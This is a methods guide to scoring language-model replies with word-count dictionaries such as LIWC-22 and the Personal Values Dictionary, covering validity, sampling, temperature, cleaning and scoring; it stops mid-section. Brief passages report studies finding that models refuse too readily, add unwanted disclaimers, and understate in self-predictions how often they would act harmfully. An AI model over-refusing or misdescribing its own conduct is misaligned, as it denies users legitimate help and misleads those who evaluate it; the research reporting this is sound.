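# Scoring language model text with LIWC and value dictionaries

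## What dictionary scoring is and why it is used on language models

Dictionary scoring measures text by counting words. A researcher draws up a list of words that stand for a psychological category, such as anger or security, and a program counts how many words in a text appear on the list. Psychologists devised the method to study people through their essays, speeches and conversations. In the 2020s researchers began using it to describe the style, emotion, morals or values in text written by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

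Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to take a job at a small company, and it replies, "A small company can teach you a lot, but the danger is real. Keep some savings to feel safe, and read the contract with caution." Say the word list for security contains only alarm, caution, danger, safe, threat and warning. Three of the reply's 25 words ("danger", "safe" and "caution") are on the list, so the reply scores 12% for security. The calculation ignores the reply's meaning and word order.

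A *dictionary*, or lexicon, is a set of such lists. Each list is a *category*, and a word in the text that matches an entry is a *hit*. A *bag of words* is a text reduced to its word counts, ignoring word order. The *construct* is what a researcher wants the score to measure, in this case how much the reply cares about security. A category and a construct often share a name, which makes them easy to confuse, although a construct can't be inspected directly the way a word list can.

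Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, or LIWC (pronounced "Luke"), is the dictionary program that psychologists use most. Its current version is LIWC-22. In *The Psychological Meaning of Words*, Tausczik and Pennebaker (2010) show how it processes the line "It was a dark and stormy night". The program looks up "it" and adds one each to its counts of function words, pronouns and impersonal pronouns. Then it looks up "was" and adds one each to verbs, auxiliary verbs and past tense. At the end of the text, it turns the counts into percentages. In an example from LIWC's *How It Works*, a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive-emotion words scores 5.0% for positive emotion. Entries can also be word stems, which can match unrelated words. Pennebaker and Francis (1999) point out in the program's early manual, *Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC)*, that the entry "plum*" would count both "plums" and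 "plumbing".

### Why a word count might measure anything

Dictionary scoring assumes that word frequency carries psychological information. In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues give the usual justification, that people refer more often to the values that matter more to them. They treat writing as a behaviour, and a reference to security as an expression of that value, just as locking the door twice might be. The reference need not be favourable. They expect an author who cares about security to use both "safe" and "dangerous" more often, so both words count towards the security score. A high score therefore suggests that the writer is preoccupied with security, whether or not they feel secure.

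Tausczik and Pennebaker explain the same idea in terms of attention, and compare tracking someone's words to tracking their gaze. People who are thinking about death, sex, money or friends will mention them. Content words, which are mostly nouns, verbs and adjectives, show what a writer is paying attention to.

Function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, show how someone is communicating and, to some extent, what they are paying attention to. English has only about 500 of them, but they make up about 55% of the words people speak, hear and read. Tausczik and Pennebaker cite an experiment in which people sitting in front of a mirror used "I" and "me" more than people without one, and other work in which people in physical or emotional pain also used these words more. Genre affects the use of function words at least as much as attention does. In Pennebaker and Francis's sample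 files, words such as "I" and "my" made up 1.6% of Lincoln's first inaugural address and 7% of a segment of Howard Stern's radio show.

All of this evidence comes from people, and the attention assumption is weaker for a chatbot, which mostly answers questions rather than picking its own subject as a diarist does. Any competent answer about smoke detectors will contain many security words, whoever or whatever wrote it. Word counts are therefore evidence about the model only where the prompt left it a choice of what to bring up.

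### Ten values and five moral foundations

Most value dictionaries take their categories from a theory by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Schwartz (2022) describes values as desirable goals that motivate action, apply across situations and serve as standards for judging people and events. The theory has ten of them, arranged in a circle. One action can easily serve two neighbours on the circle, such as stimulation and hedonism, while opposites such as stimulation and security pull against each other. Two broad conflicts organise the whole: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. Most people find all ten values desirable and differ in how they rank them, so a value score means little until one compares it with the scores for the other nine. The table follows the circle round, with the last row next to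 the first, and shortens the definitions in Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023), in *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*

| Value | Goal | Part of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independence in thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, challenge and novelty | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure and gratification | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
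| Achievement | Success by accepted social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of oneself, close others and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
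| Benevolence | Welfare of the people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Moral foundations theory tries to explain why moral codes vary so much between cultures yet share the same themes. Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other social psychologists proposed that people everywhere share a few intuitive moral concerns, on which each culture builds its own virtues. The original five are care (for those who suffer), fairness, loyalty (to one's group), authority (respect for rank and tradition) and sanctity (avoidance of what degrades or contaminates, also called purity). In the four studies of *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), liberals endorsed and used care and fairness more than the other three, while conservatives drew on all five more evenly. That result made the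 foundations attractive to anyone who wanted to detect political slant in text. In *ValuesML*, Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) describe Schwartz's values as abstract goals, many of them not moral, such as pleasure and power, and foundations as specific moral intuitions, typically triggered by a perceived violation. They also judge the evidence that the foundations hold across cultures to be more mixed than the evidence for Schwartz's values.

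### From trauma essays to chatbots

Psychologists were using computers to count words well before LIWC. Philip Stone and colleagues published the General Inquirer, a mainframe program, in 1966, but it weighted its variables in ways the user could not see. Walter Weintraub, a physician, spent about a decade counting everyday words by hand in political speeches and medical interviews. Weintraub found that using "I", "me" and "my" was associated with depression, but hardly anyone took notice.

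In the 1980s James Pennebaker found that people who wrote about emotional upheavals in their lives were physically healthier afterwards, and he wanted to know what in the essays predicted the benefit. Judges first read and rated the essays. According to Tausczik and Pennebaker, the judges disagreed on most dimensions even after thorough training, the process was slow and expensive, and the judges became depressed from reading depressing stories. So Martha Francis and Pennebaker wrote LIWC, a program that counts words instead. They began with two categories, positive and negative emotion, and had more than 80 within several weeks. The first version dates from 1993, and LIWC-22 has over 100 categories.

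Dictionaries for values came later. In 2008 Bardi, Calogero and Mullen scored a century of American newspapers with 30 words, three for each Schwartz value. The first Moral Foundations Dictionary followed in 2009. The Personal Values Dictionary (PVD), from 2020, sorts 1,068 English words into the ten Schwartz values. Fischer and colleagues ran the PVD on text from ChatGPT within months of the chatbot's release, and said they chose it because word lists are straightforward, simple and transparent. Researchers still use the method alongside newer techniques. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) applies LIWC-22 to the prose of agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. The study first strips out code, file paths and terminal output, then extracts 107 linguistic features from the record of each run.

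### Why not simply ask the model?

A questionnaire would be quicker than dictionary scoring, and many researchers have used one, but they often had to force the models to choose an answer. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four permitted answers, none of them neutral. Of the 12 earlier studies that had given this test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to force a choice. When Röttger and colleagues removed the forcing, four of their ten models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave none for about a quarter of the propositions. In 95 of the 100 invalid replies they read, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it set out arguments for both sides. A multiple-choice format discards the good deal of information in such replies.

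The forced answers were also unstable. Small changes in wording, such as asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition, moved its overall position by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. Answers also changed when models could reply at length.

These models date from early 2024, and one could object that the test was designed for people and doesn't suit machines. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) addresses that objection with much newer models and 300 questionnaire items about things chatbots do, such as refusing too readily or adding unwanted disclaimers. Contreras gave each item to 25 models 30 times, and the models described themselves very consistently. Contreras then collected 2,500 open-ended replies from the same models, had a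 panel of language models rate all of them, and had 151 people rate a sample. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the human ratings correlated .51 on average with the panel's ratings and only .09 with the models' self-descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Wordiness was the only trait on which the self-descriptions and human ratings showed some agreement (.40), and even that figure is uncertain with only 25 models.

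*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a similar result using a different approach. Models read an abstract description of a situation and predicted what they would do in it. Their predictions had almost no correlation with their actual behaviour (.04) and understated how often they would behave harmfully.

The case for studying what models write is strong, but it doesn't specifically favor dictionaries, because human readers or another language model can score free text too. Word counts are attractive because they cost almost nothing, give the same result every time, and show exactly which words produced a score. In *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) accept that language reveals values but reject dictionaries because fixed lists miss nuance and context.

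### Three claims that one score can carry

The reply about the job scored 12% for security. A modest reading of that score is that the reply contains three words from the security list, which we can confirm by counting.

A bolder claim, about the text itself, is that the reply expresses a concern for security. Fischer and colleagues write that a word's occurrence implies that the text has invoked the concept, and they cite Tausczik and Pennebaker in support. But Tausczik and Pennebaker warn that LIWC ignores context, irony and idiom, so it counts "I'm mad about him" as anger. LIWC's developers argue that stray errors matter less as a text gets longer, because a happy writer may say "mad" once but will use many other happy words and few angry ones. They advise some scepticism about any text shorter than 25 to 50 words, and the job reply is right at the bottom of that range. Their argument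 is reasonable for random errors, but it doesn't cover habitual ones. If a model ends every answer with a stock safety warning, the same misleading hits will appear in every answer, and scoring more answers won't dilute them.

The strongest claim is that the model *has* a value, or ranks one value, such as security, above another, such as stimulation. Researchers dispute what it could mean for a language model to have a value. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing on models, avoids the question of inner states by defining a construct, such as a value, as a systematic pattern in a model's responses. Under that definition the claim can at least be tested, but doing so takes many prompts on many subjects, and the same review finds that the values models display shift with the prompt. Röttger and colleagues recommend local claims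 over global ones. A word count could support a local claim such as "When giving career advice in English, this model uses more security words than that one."

*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. Reliability, the consistency of scores, is a separate property and much easier to achieve. Contreras's questionnaire was highly reliable, but its scores were almost no guide to behaviour. Word lists can fail in the same way, even when they look sensible. Contreras also counted certain phrases in the open-ended replies and compared the counts with the human ratings. People rated models that used more disclaimers as wordier (a correlation of .41). They rated models that used more refusal phrases as *less* guarded (−.42), the reverse of what the list was meant to show, and Contreras declined to interpret that count.

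Evidence that a dictionary is valid for human writers does not show that it is valid for models. Ponizovskiy and colleagues tested the PVD partly by comparing writers' word counts with the same writers' answers to a values questionnaire. That check is almost no use for a language model, because its questionnaire answers do not track its behaviour. Validity for models needs other evidence, most importantly that people who read the replies find in them what the scores indicate.

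## How the main dictionaries were built and how to choose one

The job reply scored 12% for security because someone had chosen to put "safe", "danger" and "caution" on a security list. "Safe" counts towards security in the PVD but towards care in the first Moral Foundations Dictionary, presumably because protecting people is a way of caring for them. LIWC has no security category. Its closest category is risk, which, as Ponizovskiy and colleagues note, also centres on danger and safety. These differences aren't errors, because each list serves a different purpose, but they mean that choosing a dictionary also involves choosing the theory behind it.

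### LIWC-22

*The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC-22*, by Boyd, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2022), is the newest manual that LIWC lists. It describes a dictionary of more than 12,000 entries: words, word stems, phrases and a few emoticons. Most entries, like "was" in the stormy-night line, belong to several categories. Many LIWC scores therefore overlap by design, and a text that scores high for sadness will also score high for negative emotion.

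Pennebaker turned to word counting partly to avoid relying on human judges, but judges still decided which words went on the lists. A candidate word stayed in a category only if a majority voted that it fit. When the judges couldn't decide where a word belonged, they looked at how people used it in real text, and if that didn't help they dropped it. The team then removed words that almost never occurred, searched for common words missing from the lists, and flagged words whose use correlated poorly with the rest of their category. Judges voted again on the flagged words, so a word could stay despite a poor correlation if it clearly belonged.

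The team assembled the Test Kitchen corpus to calculate the statistics. It has about 31 million words, with 1,000 texts from each of 15 kinds of English, including blogs, novels, speeches and tweets. The manual came out before ChatGPT, and its category averages describe human writing. They are useful for comparing a chatbot with a particular kind of human writer, but they can't show what is normal for a chatbot.

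The manual also reports each category's *internal consistency*, the degree to which the items of a measure rise and fall together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For a measure with *k* items,

α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score)

If the items rise and fall together, the variance of their total is much larger than the sum of their individual variances, and alpha is close to 1. If they are unrelated, alpha is near 0. In LIWC, the items are the words on a list rather than the questions in a questionnaire, and each word's score is the percentage of the text it makes up.

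Alpha computed this way is often low, even for sensible lists, because writers tend not to repeat a point in synonyms. Someone who has written "furious" is unlikely to add "livid" and "irate", whereas an angry person filling in a questionnaire can say yes to ten questions about anger. Most words on a list are also rare, and a handful of common ones supply most of the hits. LIWC's developers therefore report a second figure, based only on whether each word appears in a text at all. They calculate it with Kuder–Richardson formula 20, which is the same formula applied to yes-or-no items, and the result is usually much higher.

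But this method gives too high a figure when the texts vary in length. Long texts contain more words of every kind than short ones, so even a list of randomly chosen words will look somewhat consistent. A high figure is reassuring only if the texts were of similar length.

LIWC-22 also has four summary variables: Analytic (formal, logical writing), Clout (confidence and status), Authentic (unguarded, spontaneous writing) and Tone (positive against negative emotion). Each combines several categories and scores the result from 1 to 99 relative to a large set of comparison texts. The manual cites the research behind each variable, but the developers have not published the exact formulas. Users can list the words that produced an anger score, but for a Clout score they can only look at the categories that probably went into it and trust the developers for the rest. Ponizovskiy and colleagues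 raise the same objection to IBM's Watson Personality Insights, a commercial service that scored values from text by a method outsiders could not validate.

### The Personal Values Dictionary

The PVD's ten categories come from Schwartz's theory and were set before any words were collected. The candidate words came from three sources: an existing map of value terms and their synonyms (3,749 words), the wording of Schwartz's own questionnaires (271 words), and a list of the 20,000 most common words on the web.

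At least two experts then sorted every candidate word into one of the ten values. They dropped a word if both thought it irrelevant to values, or if they couldn't agree on which value it stood for. No word could go under two values. If "loyal" had counted for both benevolence and conformity, the two scores would have risen together automatically, and nobody could have used the dictionary to test whether neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle go together in writing. The drawback is that a word that fits two values counts towards only one.

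This left 2,570 words that looked right to experts. To test whether writers used them together, Ponizovskiy and colleagues took half of each of four collections of text: published fiction, personal blogs, American political blogs, and essays that survey participants had written about their values and their past week. They set aside words that appeared in fewer than one text in 2,000 or in nearly every text. Then they ran a factor analysis on the words for each value, a statistical technique for finding groups of items that rise and fall together.

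A word passed in a given collection if it had a loading (roughly, its correlation with the group) of at least .1 and the group made sense as part of that value. It had to pass in at least two of the four collections to stay in the dictionary. The .1 threshold is lenient, since questionnaire designers commonly require .3 or more, but it still removed almost six words in ten. The remaining 1,068 words make up the PVD. Requiring two collections was a sensible way to guard against words that signal a value only in one kind of text, such as election-year blogs. But none of the four collections resembles a chatbot's answers to questions, so a word that passed may still behave differently in those answers.

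The PVD's developers tested it on the other halves of the collections and on Facebook posts. Internal consistency (alpha) ranged from .80 to .99 across the ten values, with a mean of .94, which would be excellent for a questionnaire. These figures are based on whether each word is present or absent, so the caution about text length applies to them too. Alpha also rises with the number of items, and with about 107 words per value, an average correlation of just .13 between words is enough to give an alpha of .94. A high alpha is a fair sign that the words on a list have something in common, but it doesn't mean that any two of them are close substitutes.

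The test-retest figures are more informative, and much lower. The blog collection included 1,235 people who had posted in both 2003 and 2004, typically eight months apart. Ponizovskiy and colleagues correlated the bloggers' word counts for each value in the first year with their counts in the second. The correlations averaged .52 across the ten values, ranging from .43 for benevolence to .79 for tradition. Some of that stability had nothing to do with values, because people who write long posts or use many value words in general tend to keep doing so. When the researchers adjusted for length and *ipsatised* the scores, meaning that they expressed each value relative to the other value words in the same text, the average fell to .32.

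Squaring that correlation gives about .10, so bloggers' PVD scores in one year account for about a tenth of the variation among them in the next. Tradition was more stable, at .63, perhaps because religious people keep writing about religion. Power was barely stable, at .16. People's values may change in eight months, but the theory treats values as fairly lasting, so most of the instability probably comes from changes in what people were writing about. A researcher who scores chatbot replies faces the same problem whenever the prompts change, and has more reason to trust a difference in tradition than one in power.

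### Why "danger" and "safe" are on the same list

The PVD includes words regardless of *valence* (whether they are positive or negative), so "danger" and "safe" both count towards security. Leaving out the negative words would discard much of the evidence and make a writer who is anxious about security look indifferent to it.

The decision to put positive and negative words in the same list suits some values better than others. Hardly anyone is against safety, so talk of danger nearly always presupposes that safety is good. People do argue against tradition and power, and a text that attacks either one can still score high for it. The decision is also hard to reverse, because a researcher would have to sort the PVD's words by hand, whereas separate positive and negative lists can be merged quickly.

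### Three versions of the Moral Foundations Dictionary

The moral foundations dictionaries give each foundation a "virtue" list of words about upholding it and a "vice" list of words about violating it. *Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) used all three versions to score text from language models. It merged the vice and virtue lists because the question was which foundation a model invoked, not whether the model was praising or condemning.

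Version 1 dates from the 2009 study of liberals and conservatives. The researchers chose the words themselves, using thesauruses and conversations with colleagues. The dictionary has 324 word stems in 11 categories: a vice and a virtue list for each foundation, and one for general moral words such as "good" and "wrong". Some stems belong to more than one category. The theory's website still offers it in LIWC format under *Other Materials*. With so few stems, a chatbot reply of a hundred words can easily contain none of them.

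When experts choose a dictionary's words by judgement, their choices can change the result. In a 2012 blog post, *Which party owns which words?*, Haidt made a quick check of how often each American party used certain moral words in Congress. The theory predicted that Republicans would use more of the language of authority. Haidt first used "respect" to represent authority, but Democrats used it more. A reader objected that liberals often call for respect for people's dignity. Haidt found that "respect the rights" was a strongly Democratic phrase, so he replaced "respect" with "obedience" and got the predicted Republican lead.

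The reader was right about "respect", and "obedience" is probably the better word. But a researcher who keeps swapping words until the result fits can confirm almost any hypothesis. It is much safer to finalize the word list before scoring any text and to report any later changes.

Version 2 mainly enlarges the word lists, from about 32 words each to about 210, according to *Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0*, a page from Provalis Research, which distributes the dictionary with its text-analysis software. The dictionary's developers tested the lists on essays by more than 1,000 people from 58 countries, each of whom wrote about 100 words on one of the ten vices and virtues. They checked whether the matching list produced the most hits, and the new lists did better on average than the old ones. The test was fairly easy, since people asked to write about loyalty will probably use the word "loyalty",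 but a list that failed it would be useless. Version 2 has 2,014 words, each in a single category, and drops the general category. It is available in quanteda.dictionaries, a free package for the R programming language, whose documentation for *data_dictionary_MFD* notes that the dictionary's developers recommend it over version 1.

The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, published in 2020, used a crowd instead of experts. Several hundred Americans each read news articles with one foundation in mind and highlighted the passages that seemed to express it. A word's weight for care is the share of its appearances that people looking for care highlighted. If they saw "kill" 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, its weight for care is 0.8. Each of the 3,270 words has a weight and a sentiment score for each of the five foundations, with the sentiment scores taken from the average tone of the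 highlighted passages.

Graded weights handle ambiguous words better than an all-or-nothing list does, and they are based on how ordinary readers react rather than on what psychologists think readers ought to notice. But they also make a score harder to explain, because it may come from forty words that each had a little to do with loyalty in the news, rather than from four loyalty words that can simply be counted. The articles all date from the three months around the start of 2017, just after Donald Trump's first election, so the weights partly reflect what American newspapers were moralising about at the time. That makes them a rather odd standard for a chatbot's advice on a family quarrel.

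The choice of version affects the results. In a test on 1,985 news articles, correlations between the extended dictionary's score for each foundation and version 2's lists for the same foundation ranged from .16 (the loyalty vice list) to .62 (the care vice list). Two researchers using different versions could both report loyalty scores and be measuring largely different things. Wang and Inbar describe the same problem in research on American political texts, such as party platforms and speeches in Congress, where the link between ideology and moral language was inconsistent and depended on which dictionary researchers used.

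The 2009 study's comparison of word counts in liberal and conservative sermons made the foundations popular for detecting political slant. Jeremy Frimer, who led the work on version 2, retested it in *Do liberals and conservatives use different moral languages?* (2019), with two large replications in religious settings and six extensions to politics, the media and organisations. The predicted differences appeared 30% of the time on average, and were 38 times smaller than in the original. When Frimer pooled the results, conservatives used slightly more purity words (a correlation of .14) and authority words (.05), but fewer loyalty words (−.08), and there was no reliable difference for care or fairness. The theory may be wrong about how people talk, or the lists may measure it poorly, and we can't tell which from word counts alone. Either way, using many care words and few authority words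 is not enough to show that a model is liberal.

### Letting the data choose the categories

The PVD and the moral dictionaries are *theory-driven*, meaning their categories come from a theory. Even for the extended moral dictionary, the crowd of readers looked for five foundations chosen in advance. To build a *data-driven* list, a program finds groups of words that people tend to use together, without starting from set categories.

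Ryan Boyd, who worked on both LIWC-22 and the PVD, had tried this in 2015. As Ponizovskiy and colleagues recount, Boyd's team asked more than 700 people to fill in Schwartz's questionnaire and write two essays, one about their values and one about what they had done in the past week. A program found 16 themes in the values essays and 26 in the essays about the week. The value themes predicted what people wrote about their week better than the questionnaire scores did, and the result held up in a second study, on Facebook posts. This is a real success for the data-driven approach, though the comparison slightly favored the themes, because they and the outcomes they predicted were both drawn from the same people's writing.

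Such lists are hard to compare because teams that start from different texts end up with different categories. An Estonian study found six groups of values, a study of Spanish, German and Dutch terms found five, and another project produced a tree of 100 categories. An analysis of English and German value terms produced a map that matched no existing theory. Ponizovskiy and colleagues argue that these structures mix features of values with features of the particular texts, so findings from one are hard to combine with findings from another.

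The problem would be worse for chatbots, because themes drawn from a model's replies would largely reproduce the topics of the prompts, with one theme for the cooking questions and another for the legal ones. The themes would be useful for exploring what comes up in a model's replies when the prompt leaves the topic open, and for finding habits that no psychologist thought to list, but they would be a poor basis for comparing models on a value such as security.

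A dictionary can also start from a theory other than these two. Malik, Youk and colleagues (2025), in *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*, used crowd-sourced annotation to build a dictionary for a rival theory, which holds that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. Someone who doubts the five foundations can score the same replies under both theories and check whether the conclusion holds.

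### Matching the dictionary to the question

The choice of dictionary should follow from the question. For a narrow question, such as which of two models brings up safety more in career advice, the PVD's security list is the clear choice. LIWC is the natural choice for judging whether a model sounds warm or stiff, since a value dictionary won't help. When two dictionaries both seem suitable, running both takes a few minutes, and any disagreement between them is useful to know about before publication.

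Price and language also limit the choice. LIWC is not free, so *Dictionary methods*, an online chapter on classifying text, also introduces R packages that can apply other dictionaries. The value and moral dictionaries described here are in English. Translating a list word by word is risky because a translated word can have other meanings and a different frequency in the new language.

When no existing list fits, as with flattery or needless disclaimers, a researcher has to write one. In LIWC's *Dictionary Workbench*, the user types in some words and the program suggests others with similar meanings, using models trained on social media, out-of-copyright books and other text. The user then picks which to keep. This choice matters more than the suggestions, because such models often treat opposites such as "safe" and "unsafe" as similar. A new list also starts with no evidence that it measures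 what it is meant to.

| Question about the replies | Dictionary | Theory | Size | Licence | Language | Positive and negative words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What are their style and emotional tone? | LIWC-22 | No single theory | Over 12,000 entries | Paid | English; translations mostly of earlier versions | Separate categories for emotion and tone |
| Which broad goals do they bring up? | PVD | Schwartz's ten values | 1,068 words | Free | English | Counted together |
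| How do they compare with older studies of moral language? | Moral Foundations Dictionary 1 | Five moral foundations | 324 stems | Free | English | Separate vice and virtue lists |
| Which moral concerns do they name outright? | Moral Foundations Dictionary 2 | Five moral foundations | 2,014 words | Free | English | Separate vice and virtue lists |
| Which moral concerns would news readers sense in them? | Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary | Five moral foundations | 3,270 weighted words | Free | English | A sentiment score for each word and foundation |
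| How often do they show a habit that no list covers? | A new list | The researcher's own | As needed | Free, unless built in LIWC | Any | The researcher decides |

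## Collecting model replies and turning them into scores

Suppose a researcher wants to use the PVD to find out whether one chatbot brings up security more than another. The researcher writes 60 open questions, such as "Should our town let people swim in the old quarry?", and asks both models each question ten times, which produces 1,200 replies. Comparing the replies fairly requires a series of small decisions, some of which can change the result.

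### Collecting the replies

Companies often replace the model behind a product name, so nobody can repeat a study that identifies its model only as "ChatGPT". Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024) compared relationship advice from people and GPT-4 in *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*, and they give the dated model version, gpt-4-0125-preview. A study should also report the collection date and any system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question). Each question should start a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Wording each question in more than one way also helps, and Simmons wrote five prompt templates to check whether the results depended on phrasing.

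The *temperature* setting controls how randomly the model picks each next token (a word or piece of a word). At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and higher settings make less likely tokens more probable. Researchers have not agreed on a value. Simmons used 0, Fischer and colleagues used 1, and Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, used 0.7. Kleinberg and colleagues drew a random temperature for every request because they found no clear guidance.

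In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, so it isn't enough that a temperature of 0 seems to make replies repeatable. If a model normally warns about drowning in 60% of its replies to the quarry question, at temperature 0 it may do so every time, and the score will overstate how often it normally gives the warning. Miller gives a similar example with true-or-false questions, where a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Temperature 0 rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions, and repeating the questions doesn't reduce it.

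Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee identical replies either. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, points out that commercial services still give varying answers at that setting. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a test of models' cultural values, report that the company got 80 different replies from 1,000 runs of a single open-weight model. The main cause is that servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch slightly changes how numbers are rounded. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that the number and version of the graphics processors also affect the replies, especially for reasoning models, where a tiny early difference can change the rest of the chain of thought.

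Researchers can't choose the temperature for many newer models. An error message in a developer forum thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, shows a GPT-5 model rejecting any temperature except the default of 1. According to OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, a request that sets the temperature for Claude 5 Sonnet will succeed, but the setting will have no effect. A researcher could therefore report a temperature of 0 without realizing it was never applied. For most studies, it makes sense to keep the default settings, since most users get those, and to record them along with the reasoning effort level.

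Because replies vary, one reply per prompt is not enough. If the only reply about the quarry warns of drowning, nobody can tell whether the model nearly always gives that warning or happened to give it this once. Repeats show how much of a score is luck, but they have limits, which Miller's analysis makes clear. With *n* prompts and *K* replies to each,

variance of the average score = (variance between prompts + variance within prompts / *K*) / *n*

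Scores vary between prompts because the questions call for different things, and within prompts because replies to the same question differ by chance. Repeating prompts reduces only the within-prompt variance. In Miller's example, where the within-prompt variance is twice the between-prompt variance, collecting two replies per prompt instead of one cuts the total variance by a third and collecting four cuts it by half, but even an unlimited number would cut it by only two thirds. Didenko and colleagues cite another analysis in which going from 1 repeat to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from .347 to .365.

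After a handful of replies to each prompt, the money is better spent on new prompts than on more repeats. Word counts are noisy, so five to ten replies per prompt is a reasonable start. A small pilot will show how much a category's scores vary between prompts and between replies to the same prompt.

The last setting is reply length. Simmons stopped every reply at 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, and Fischer and colleagues asked for 300 tokens. A cap keeps the lengths similar but can cut a reply off mid-sentence. Asking for "about 150 words" in the prompt and setting the cap well above that is usually better, unless wordiness is part of what the study measures.

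### Cleaning the text

Suppose a 131-word reply about the quarry begins, "As an AI language model, I can't judge your quarry's safety." If "safety" is on the security list, this stock sentence adds a hit that has little to do with the model's advice. The reply scores 3.05% for security with the sentence (four hits in 131 words) and 2.5% without it (three hits in 120 words).

Fischer and colleagues dealt with such openings by deleting the first sentence of a reply whenever it contained one of a few set phrases, such as "As an AI" or "AI language model,". This rule was sensible for ChatGPT in 2023, but it misses a disclaimer in the second sentence and would delete a useful sentence that began "As an AI researcher, you should...". Newer models also use different stock phrases. It is safer to list each model's most frequent opening and closing sentences and base the rules on those.

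Researchers should keep the boilerplate if they are studying what users read, but remove it if they are studying which concerns a model raises about swimming in a quarry. Scoring the replies both ways takes little extra work and shows how much the boilerplate affects the results.

Researchers should count refusals, report the rate for each model and leave them out of the word scores. Refusals are short and tend to mention harm or safety, so even a few can raise a model's security score considerably. If one model refuses far more often than the other, a fair comparison uses only the prompts that both models answered, which will probably be the tamer ones.

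Replies also repeat words from the prompt. Fischer and colleagues asked ChatGPT to elaborate on questionnaire items about values. If a reply restates the item, the dictionary counts words that the researchers supplied, so they ran the dictionary on the items as a check. Scorers can ignore words that appear in the prompt, but this loses information if the prompt mentions danger and the model goes on to discuss it for three paragraphs. Prompts that contain no dictionary words, like the quarry question, avoid the problem.

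Chatbots often format their answers in markdown, which marks bold text with asterisks and headings with hash signs. A program that splits text only at spaces will treat "\*\*danger\*\*" as a different word from "danger" and miss it. Researchers should remove code blocks and web addresses entirely, since a variable called "power" isn't evidence of the model's interest in power. They should also remove any visible reasoning before the answer, unless the study is about reasoning.

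Length caps can also skew the scores, because models often leave their caveats until the end and a cap can remove security words, especially from the wordier model. Most services report why a reply stopped, so the replies that hit the cap can be identified. The best fix is to collect those replies again with a higher cap. The next best is to drop the unfinished sentence and report how many replies this affected.

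The researcher should settle all these rules before looking at any scores and apply them equally to both models. The original replies are worth keeping in case a rule turns out to be a mistake.

### Matching words to categories

The program first splits each reply into words, a step called *tokenising*, and usually converts them to lower case. These are ordinary words, unlike the fragments that a language model works with. Most problems come from hyphens and apostrophes. "Well-being" may count as one word or two, which affects both the matches and the total word count. Some models write curly apostrophes while a word list may use straight ones, so "don’t" in a reply can fail to match "don't" in the list. This can affect LIWC's counts of pronouns and negations, but it hardly affects value dictionaries.

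Then the program looks for each word in the dictionary. If a list contains "danger" as a whole word rather than a stem, "dangers" doesn't count unless it has its own entry. Stemming the replies, which means cutting each word down to its stem, is safe only if the dictionary's entries go through the same process. Kleinberg and colleagues used stemming for a separate analysis of word frequencies, and their results include "realli" and "tri", from "really" and "try". A dictionary entry for "really" would not match "realli".

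The scoring program should match phrases before single words. If a dictionary lists "kind of" as a hedge and "kind" as a benevolence word, the program should match "kind of" first and then skip past both words. Otherwise, "it's kind of deep" will count as benevolence.

A word in several categories adds one to the count for each, as "was" did in the stormy-night line. This is harmless when each category is used separately, but adding categories together counts some words more than once. The PVD assigns each word to only one value, so it doesn't have this problem.

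Fischer and colleagues matched words to the dictionary with quanteda, a text-analysis package for R. They used it to make a table with a row for each reply and a column for each word, then kept only the columns for dictionary words. Anyone who follows this method should save each reply's total word count before dropping the other columns, because most scores depend on it.

### From hits to scores

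After cleaning, the quarry reply has 120 words. Three are security words ("safe", "danger" and "caution"), two are universalism words ("environment" and "society") and one is a self-direction word ("individual"). No words match the other seven values.

The simplest score is the raw count:

raw count = hits in the category

This gives 3, 2 and 1. Fischer and colleagues used raw counts without adjusting for length, which is defensible when the replies are all about equally long. Otherwise the longer reply has an unfair advantage, and most researchers divide by the number of words:

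percentage = 100 × hits in the category / all words in the reply

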